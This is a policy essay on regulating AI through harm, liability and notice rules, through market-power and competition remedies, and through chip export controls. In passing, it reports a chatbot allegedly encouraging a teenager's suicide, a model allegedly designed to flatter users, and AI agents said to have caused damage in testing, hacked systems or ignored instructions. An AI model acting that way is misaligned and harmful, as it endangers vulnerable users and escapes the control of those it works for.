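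This law can apply to software makers as well as employers. Derek Mobley sued Workday itself, saying that companies using its hiring software had rejected more than 100 of his applications. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let applicants over 40 from across the country join it. Workday denies discriminating.

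But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision and almost never sees other applicants' results. Supporters of harms-focused regulation therefore want companies to tell people when an automated system is judging them (notice) and to study whom a system might harm before using it (an impact assessment). The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists among bills before Congress, would create federal protections of this kind. The need is greater because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent.

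### Europe, Colorado and New York City

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by its uses. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, such as predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

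Other uses are legal but "high-risk", including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and much police work. Before selling such a system, its maker must check the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so a person can oversee it. Employers that use one must tell workers and job applicants. Public bodies and lenders must assess its effect on people's rights. The Act treats general-purpose models separately.

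The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses should have begun on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and moved them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover now begin on August 2, 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason for a delay, but it leaves job applicants without the new protections for another 16 months.

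Colorado passed a similar law in 2024. It gave developers and deployers a duty of care to protect people from discrimination when AI plays a large part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps notice, explanation and human review but drops the duty of care and the compulsory assessments.

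As a result, neither system has a record that could show whether broad assessment duties reduce discrimination. The evidence from New York City is limited and discouraging. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are important enough to be covered. An assessment rule that leaves employers this much discretion gives applicants little to rely on.

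### Injury to children and vulnerable users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so the estimate implies over a million people a week. OpenAI's choices about how ChatGPT responds therefore affect a very large number of people at risk. The estimate does not show that the chatbot caused their distress, since people in distress may turn to it for help.

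The individual cases are more direct evidence of injury, although most of what the public knows about them comes from one side's lawyers. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in another.

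States are now suing AI companies, as families have. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported in January that Kentucky had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to chatbot characters. A month before the suit, 42 attorneys general wrote to technology companies demanding better safeguards. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state cites Raine's death and a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University.

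Florida's ten counts rely on ordinary law. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability among them. The deception claim may be the easiest to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI told customers with what it knew. For negligence and strict liability, the state must prove that the product contributed to an injury, which is hard when a teenager was already unwell or a gunman made his own decisions.

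A coalition of states was also investigating OpenAI by June 12, and eight more attorneys general sued it on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

OpenAI responds that it has already changed the product. In a statement carried by Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), the company cited a more protective version for minors, age-estimation software and parental controls. Users whose age is uncertain get the protective version by default. These changes address much of what the states want for children. They also weaken any claim that such protections were impractical, although they do not prove that the earlier product was defective.

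Courts have decided little so far. In 2025, a federal judge allowed a product-liability claim against Character.AI over another teenager's death to proceed, but the parties settled in January 2026. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which covers product litigation mainly from the defence side, noted in December that no court had decided liability in the chatbot cases. Lawsuits have put pressure on companies, but a settlement sets no precedent and usually keeps the evidence private.

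Several states have therefore written rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds protections for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In April 2026, Colorado's House passed a bill on conversational AI by 40 votes to 24, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-April-21-2026* (2026).

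The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, goes further and would bar minors from AI companions. A ban is simpler to state than a duty to design chatbots safely, but it would require operators to verify every user's age, including adults', and would not protect vulnerable adults.

### Sexual deepfakes

Responsibility is clearest with sexual deepfakes, because someone chose to make each image and the person depicted did not consent. The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with such images, and one in 17 had been targeted themselves.

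Tools that anyone can use have made the problem much larger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images and did not examine users' requests, so the total includes an unknown number of images of people who were invented or had consented.

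American law has first targeted the people who publish the images and the sites that host them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice (Steptoe, 2025). Another bill would let victims sue anyone who knowingly makes or distributes forged intimate images. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe (2026). Both measures help victims only after an image exists, and a lawsuit is little use against an anonymous classmate or a defendant with no money.

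Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment that created the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A ban on one plainly harmful use needs few technical standards and disrupts almost no legitimate business, whereas banks and employers have good reasons to use software that ranks people.

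### Who pays, and the House liability draft

Supporters have a strong case that a company is responsible for an AI system's harms when it both builds and runs the system, or speaks to customers through it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its website chatbot gave a bereaved passenger. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the facts themselves.

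Responsibility is less clear when one company develops a model, another deploys it and a customer gives it instructions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few American precedents establish which of them must pay for the damage an agent causes, or how careful a developer must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil warned that nobody would be liable if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted.

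These gaps are also relevant to the Trump administration's position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Like the harms camp, they prefer to make companies pay, but if existing law has gaps, relying on it alone would leave some victims without compensation.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill intended to close the gaps. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under a standard called strict liability, developers would have to pay for harm their agents cause even if they had taken reasonable care.

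If an AI agent handling a company's invoices breaks into a supplier's computers, an ordinary negligence rule requires the supplier to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is in the developer's training and testing records. Under strict liability, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has written a strict-liability bill, adds that developers now use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the underlying model.

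Victims would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm. A careful developer could also end up paying for a customer's reckless instructions, unless the law let it recover the money from the customer. This objection is serious for ordinary business software, where the customer may know more about the risks, but weaker for an agent that ignores its instructions.

Two Senate bills keep more of the traditional approach. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers over negligent design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. A bill from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to reasonably limit their models' hacking skills. Liability legislation may have better prospects now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms.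 The party is preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Dangers that arise before deployment

Critics who focus on catastrophe object that rules on how AI is used take effect too late, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing and thieves could steal a model before its release. A law about hiring or companionship would not apply at that stage.

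Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reply that even present harms require oversight of design and training as well as deployment. The hospital software, for example, was biased because its designer chose to predict cost, and no amount of care by the doctors who used it would have corrected that. Tokson and colleagues add that the same tests can help address both present harms and catastrophic risks, since people who probe a model for toxic answers also learn how easy it is to manipulate and what dangerous information it contains.

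Harms-focused law already reaches some design decisions. Florida's complaint alleges that GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, was designed to flatter and agree with users, according to PPC Land. A company that expects to pay for the effects of flattery has a reason to train its next model differently. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the AI LEAD Act would explicitly cover the process used to produce a system. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would intervene even earlier by requiring AI engineers to hold professional licences, as doctors do, so that they could resist an employer's pressure to cut corners.

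The reply works for faults that eventually reach a customer, and strict liability could also cover harm to a company that an agent hacked during a test. But the reply doesn't work for a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, because nobody can sue until there is an injury. Europe's product rules have a similar limit, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Closing that gap requires a rule that applies to the model itself whatever its eventual use, such as compulsory testing or secure storage.

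American states might lose the power to write some of these rules. In June 2026 Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let states regulate how people use AI, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. States could probably still regulate hiring tools. The bill might or might not bar a state law requiring developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, since such a law protects users by regulating development.

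## The case for regulating the market power of AI companies

Some people who want AI regulated think the central problem is who controls it. A few companies supply the chips, the computing power and many of the advanced models that other businesses need to offer AI products. These companies can raise prices, favour their own products and turn their profits into political influence, even if their models are safe and unbiased. Supporters of market-power regulation would use competition law and the kind of rules governments have long applied to railways and telephone networks.

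Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that market structure also contributes to harms that people usually treat as separate from it, such as bias and loss of privacy. If more companies competed, customers could choose less biased or more private products. That works when the customer is also the person at risk, but it would do less for job applicants whom a bank ranks with AI software, because the bank chooses the software and may not want to pay more for a fairer ranking.

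Concentration also lets one failure affect many businesses at once. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud services in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps in several countries.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers. When they wrote, ChatGPT was an application that ran on an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, which used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

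The chip layer is the most concentrated. Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, according to estimates from 2023. Only TSMC and Samsung could manufacture such small and powerful chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines needed for the smallest ones. Nvidia's share may have fallen since, because Amazon and Google design AI chips too. But customers could use those chips only through Amazon's and Google's own clouds, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority.

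Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 61% of business spending on cloud infrastructure (rented processing power and storage) in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their share had risen to 67% by the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which uses Synergy's data.

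Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage market share. In late 2025 Amazon had 29% of the cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, which gives 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410. The other companies were much smaller and would add little. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so the cloud market as a whole fell short. But these shares cover every kind of cloud service, and the cloud companies have acknowledged that few companies provide computing for AI.

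The leading cloud companies also compete with one another. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google's rose by three, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

In April 2024, Amodei said that training a model cost close to $1 billion at the time and would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Narechania has argued that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train. One company with 100 million customers needs $50 from each to recover the cost, while five companies with 20 million customers apiece need $250 from each. Running a model is also expensive, and that cost grows with use, so the largest company's real cost advantage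 is less than fivefold.

High costs have not kept out every competitor. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. Narechania and Sitaraman still doubt that freely available models can solve the problem of market power, because their users must get chips and computing power from the same few suppliers.

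The application layer is the most crowded, and new companies enter it constantly. Most application companies depend on suppliers in the other three layers, and some of those suppliers sell competing applications.

### How power passes from one layer to the next

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers, own stakes in some of them and sell models of their own. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of the money would go back to the investors. Anthropic had committed to spending at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested.

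A cloud company that invests $4 billion in an AI developer gets a stake and a customer for billions of dollars' worth of computing. It can therefore afford to offer better terms than a pension fund, which would get only the stake for the same money. A smaller cloud company that can't invest billions may never get the chance to compete for that customer.

The FTC staff found other terms that tied the companies together. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before offering it on the partner's cloud. Cloud companies also received confidential information from developers whose products competed with theirs, including weekly revenue trends in one case. Moving to another cloud is also slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later.

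Other developers may suffer when computing is scarce. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing and couldn't commit to long contracts. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", according to an agency press release.

Bundling lets companies extend their market power to AI applications. In October 2025, Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers when it added the AI assistant Copilot to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. According to the regulator, Microsoft did not tell customers they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The case concerns consumer law, but it also shows the problem for rival assistants,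 which have to win over people who already pay for Copilot.

The FTC study called its concerns "areas to watch" and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. It covered only three partnerships, and the staff said that a full competition analysis was beyond its scope. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* therefore goes too far in treating the study as proof that the agency looked for a problem and found none. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stresses AI's promise for innovation and growth. The partnerships also gave two young companies the discounted computing they needed to challenge Google.

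Some of these partnerships have since become less exclusive. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing in October 2025, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon days later. That November, Anthropic, already a customer of Amazon and Google, promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. The largest developers are therefore less dependent on any one supplier than the FTC staff feared, although more of their suppliers are now also their investors. There is no comparable evidence that small developers have become less dependent.

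### The remedies

Ordinary antitrust enforcement is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. ChatGPT appeared while the case was under way, and a judge decided on remedies in September 2025, with appeals still to come. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer rules that apply in advance, though they would keep antitrust enforcement.

Merger control can stop a dominant company from buying a future rival. Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, gives the example of Facebook, which bought Instagram while struggling with the move to mobile phones. The FTC let the purchase go ahead in 2012, sued to undo it in 2020 and lost in November 2025, when a judge found that the company, now called Meta, no longer had a monopoly. If a regulator waits, the market may change too much for it to act.

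AI companies can also gain much of what a merger offers without buying a company. In 2024 Microsoft hired the head of the start-up Inflection, Amazon hired the head of Adept, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back the head of Character.AI. Regulators can apply merger law to such deals if they read it broadly. The UK's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it because it saw no threat to competition.

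Separation of business lines would bar a company from competing with customers who depend on it. In 1906 Congress prohibited railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could charge rival mines more. A similar rule for AI might prohibit cloud companies from selling their own models or owning stakes in developers. This would remove the cloud companies' incentive to favour their own products, but it would also deprive developers of some of their richest investors.

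A non-discrimination duty is milder, because a cloud company could still develop models but would have to offer computing to rivals on the same terms as to its own staff and partners. Deciding which terms are the same is difficult, since a customer who commits to five years of heavy use can reasonably expect a lower price than one who wants a thousand chips for a weekend. A cloud company could use that difference to hide favouritism.

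Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers. Nvidia's programming software works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer who changes chips may have to rewrite code. Many cloud companies have also charged customers for moving their data elsewhere. The EU's Data Act is due to prohibit charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027, but this won't reduce the work of rewriting code for different chips.

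Public computing would give researchers and small companies an alternative to commercial cloud services. The main US effort is the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024. Its planners had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, while Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024. A public system of the planned size could support university research and independent testing, but it could not compete in developing the most advanced models.

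### Competition cases and AI Now's doubts

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that the US cases against Google and Meta would not address the sources of the AI industry's power. It expected the Trump administration to pursue the companies over censorship while helping their AI businesses grow.

The Google ruling went further than AI Now expected by prohibiting exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini assistant as well as its search engine. The judge also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. AI can therefore weaken a company's existing monopoly while giving it a chance to build another.

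European authorities have begun to address AI more directly. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms before any abuse is proven. In December it opened a case against Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and two months later it said it intended to order Meta to restore their access while the case continued. The Meta case is an example of a company's power in one market, messaging, affecting competition in another, AI assistants.

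AI Now also questions whether competition is enough. It objects to the belief that AI's current path is inevitable, which it says leads governments to subsidise the industry and treat regulation as a handicap in a race with China. It argues that even the National AI Research Resource, meant as a counterweight to the companies, became a project for national competitiveness. Narechania and Sitaraman want fairer competition partly because they expect it to produce more innovation. AI Now also questions the direction of that innovation, since ten companies competing to sell employee-monitoring software would still produce more monitoring.

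### The populist version

Populists share this concern about control and apply it to wages, privacy and household bills. According to Winsor's *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein calls their view "AI populism" and says it treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". Winsor also cites a poll in which 65% of voters agreed with a statement that AI executives are "part of a corrupt elite". The statement also mentioned addictive products, political manipulation and profits, so some voters may have agreed with only part of it.

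Democrats have disagreed about how far to go. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported in January that some wanted to challenge technology billionaires and oppose data centres, while others preferred an approach friendlier to innovation and feared losing more support in Silicon Valley.

In August 2026 the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats, presented a plan to limit AI surveillance, ban superintelligence and tax AI to pay for jobs, according to Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026). The caucus would refuse to renew certain warrantless surveillance powers without reform, and would stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need legal authority to collect. Its chair, Greg Casar, hoped the privacy measures would attract conservatives who distrust government surveillance. Democracy Now!'s *Congressional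 Progressive Caucus Unveils “Affordability Agenda” Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026) reported that in May the caucus had also proposed banning companies from using personal data and AI to set prices.

The jobs proposal is already a bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever was higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. A company that used an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. The tax rate would rise with unemployment.

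Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax would raise little if AI turned out not to replace millions of workers. That is doubtful because the tax falls on sales, so a company could sell a great deal of AI that helps people work without replacing them and still owe it. The rising rate has a similar flaw, since unemployment can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

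Evidence from 2026 on whether AI is reducing young workers' employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to Head Topics, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

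The caucus also fears that the public will pay if AI investments fail. In late October, Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution against bailing out companies or executives hurt by the collapse of an AI bubble, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026).

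### Data centres on the ballot

Ordinary voters encounter the AI industry most directly through data centres. According to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and went against the industry in 40. Ohio held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban on data centres to the city's charter, and voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta project.

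Places that hold such votes tend to have organised opposition already, so the 41 results may not represent the whole country. But hostility to data centres evidently extends beyond those places. In an NBC exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after campaigning for a pause on new data centres until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

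Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that electricity costs and local control were among voters' main concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years. Public money was also an issue. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and that a local organiser said rural voters linked such spending with school closures.

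Data centres' effect on electricity bills varies by region. The independent monitor of PJM, a power market that covers all or part of 13 eastern states, estimated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing a year's generating capacity. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also in 2025, found that prices had generally risen less in states where demand grew, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. A new data centre can lower bills where there is spare capacity and raise them where supply is short. A rule that makes data centres pay for the new power plants and lines they need would address the problem more precisely than a ban.

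These votes also do little to reduce concentration. Local bans give residents some control over the industry's growth, but the same few companies still own the existing data centres. If construction slows, computing becomes scarcer, and companies that already own large data centres gain an advantage over those still trying to build one. Stanciuc reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

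### More competition or fewer developers

Supporters of regulating market power usually want more companies to compete. People who fear catastrophe have reasons to want few frontier developers, because a regulator can watch five companies more closely than 50, and each new rival gives the others another reason to hurry.

Suppose that each frontier developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year. With five developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 20 developers it is about 33%. The numbers are invented, but under these assumptions adding 15 developers raises the risk of disaster even if they are as careful as the first five.

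Advocates of regulating market power answer that AI developers are already racing, even though there are only a handful of them. Cloud companies that profit when developers use more computing help fund the race. The incidents of summer 2026 involved models from two of the largest developers. A dominant company may also be harder to supervise, because it can outspend its regulator and a government that depends on its products may hesitate to punish it. These are good reasons not to trust a small group of unsupervised companies, but they do not show that a larger group would be safer.

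Most of the remedies do not require more frontier developers. Interoperability and non-discrimination rules could help many companies build products on existing models without increasing the number that train the most powerful ones. Separating cloud companies from developers might slow the AI race by cutting off some of the developers' funding. Competition and safety conflict most over cheap computing for start-ups, if it is plentiful enough to train frontier models, and over open-weight models, which increase competition but cannot be withdrawn once released.

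Governments can also accept concentration in one layer of the AI industry and regulate it like a utility, as they do with electricity grids. They could then require a company in that layer to meet safety standards as well as serve its customers fairly. Because there are few chip makers, governments can already exert control through them, as the United States does when it restricts exports.

The two positions also clash over agreements to slow down. If car makers agreed to delay better cars, competition authorities would treat them as a cartel. Amodei's proposal that developers agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress is open to the same suspicion, because the limits could protect the companies that set them. Supporters answer that the government would take part. A narrow legal exemption could let companies agree on tests and training limits under public supervision, while prohibiting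 any agreement on prices, customers or access to chips. Companies outside the agreement could still move faster unless the law bound them too.

The Sanders bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development tries to combine the two positions. Sanders and Casar introduced it on September 23, 2026, and it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The argument for it, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), is that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules." A pause would stop both new and existing companies from developing AI. But it would also leave today's leaders with the best models for as long as it lasted, so someone worried about market power would want the bill to require fair access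 for other businesses.

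## The case for regulating AI as a matter of national security

In the AI debate, "competition" can also mean rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China. Fear of losing that rivalry is a common argument against regulation. In the preamble to his 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump called global technological dominance a "national security imperative", and the plan relied on removing regulatory barriers to achieve it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*.

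The same fear leads people to support some kinds of regulation. They argue that if AI is a source of military power, the government should guard its ingredients as it guards weapons. They want it to keep advanced chips from rival states, stop spies from stealing trained models, and test whether new models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. One person can hold both views, because a ban on selling chips to China does not slow American AI developers.

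### Chips and the argument over selling them

Chips are easier to control than software because people can't copy them the way they copy a program, and because the United States and its partners dominate every stage of production. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's shortage of advanced chips the main obstacle to its overtaking the United States in AI. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites some Chinese support for this view. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the lack of computing power.

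The Trump administration has taken both sides on export controls. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them a few months later, and in December agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200. David Sacks, then at the White House, argued that strict controls had helped Chinese chip makers such as Huawei win customers. In this view, the United States keeps more influence if Chinese AI runs on American chips. The government would also collect a 25% tariff, although critics question whether that is legal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that the Constitution forbids export taxes and that a statute bars the Commerce Department from charging for export licences.

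A January 2026 rule limited exports of the H200 and a similar AMD chip to half of each chip's US sales. Khawam calculates that China could still have acquired the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice as many such chips as its own factories were likely to make that year. Exporters also had to certify that their customers would keep the chips from the Chinese military, but Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security doubted that anyone could verify this, since a buyer can move chips once they are inside China.

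China's response also weakens Sacks's argument. The government told technology companies to pause their H200 orders, and later reportedly made them buy Chinese chips alongside American ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers the pause a negotiating tactic. If he is right, China wants both imported chips and its own chip industry, so selling it chips would not create the dependence that Sacks expects.

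American companies have conflicting commercial interests in chip sales to China. Nvidia profits from the sales, while AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He has a commercial reason to oppose them as well as a security one.

### The defence bill

Supporters of tighter controls have repeatedly tried to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In 2025 they tried with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that Microsoft supported the act and Nvidia opposed it. The Senate included it in its defence bill but the House did not, and negotiators dropped it after Nvidia and the White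 House lobbied against it.

Three bills followed in 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales, the Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2. The bill would have banned exports of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips to China and several other countries. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress 30 days before granting a licence, and Congress could have blocked the sale by passing a joint resolution. The committee borrowed this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. In practice, the procedure is useful because it makes sales public and gives committees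 time to bargain with officials.

In July, the Senate managers of the 2026 defence bill planned to add all three measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Three conservative groups then urged House leaders to keep the measures in the final law, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. One of the groups, American Compass, described a test for the less powerful chips that differed from the 30-day notice: sales must not strengthen an adversary's military or leave American buyers short.

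Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures in early December. By December 9 all three were in the House's final version, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would now block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

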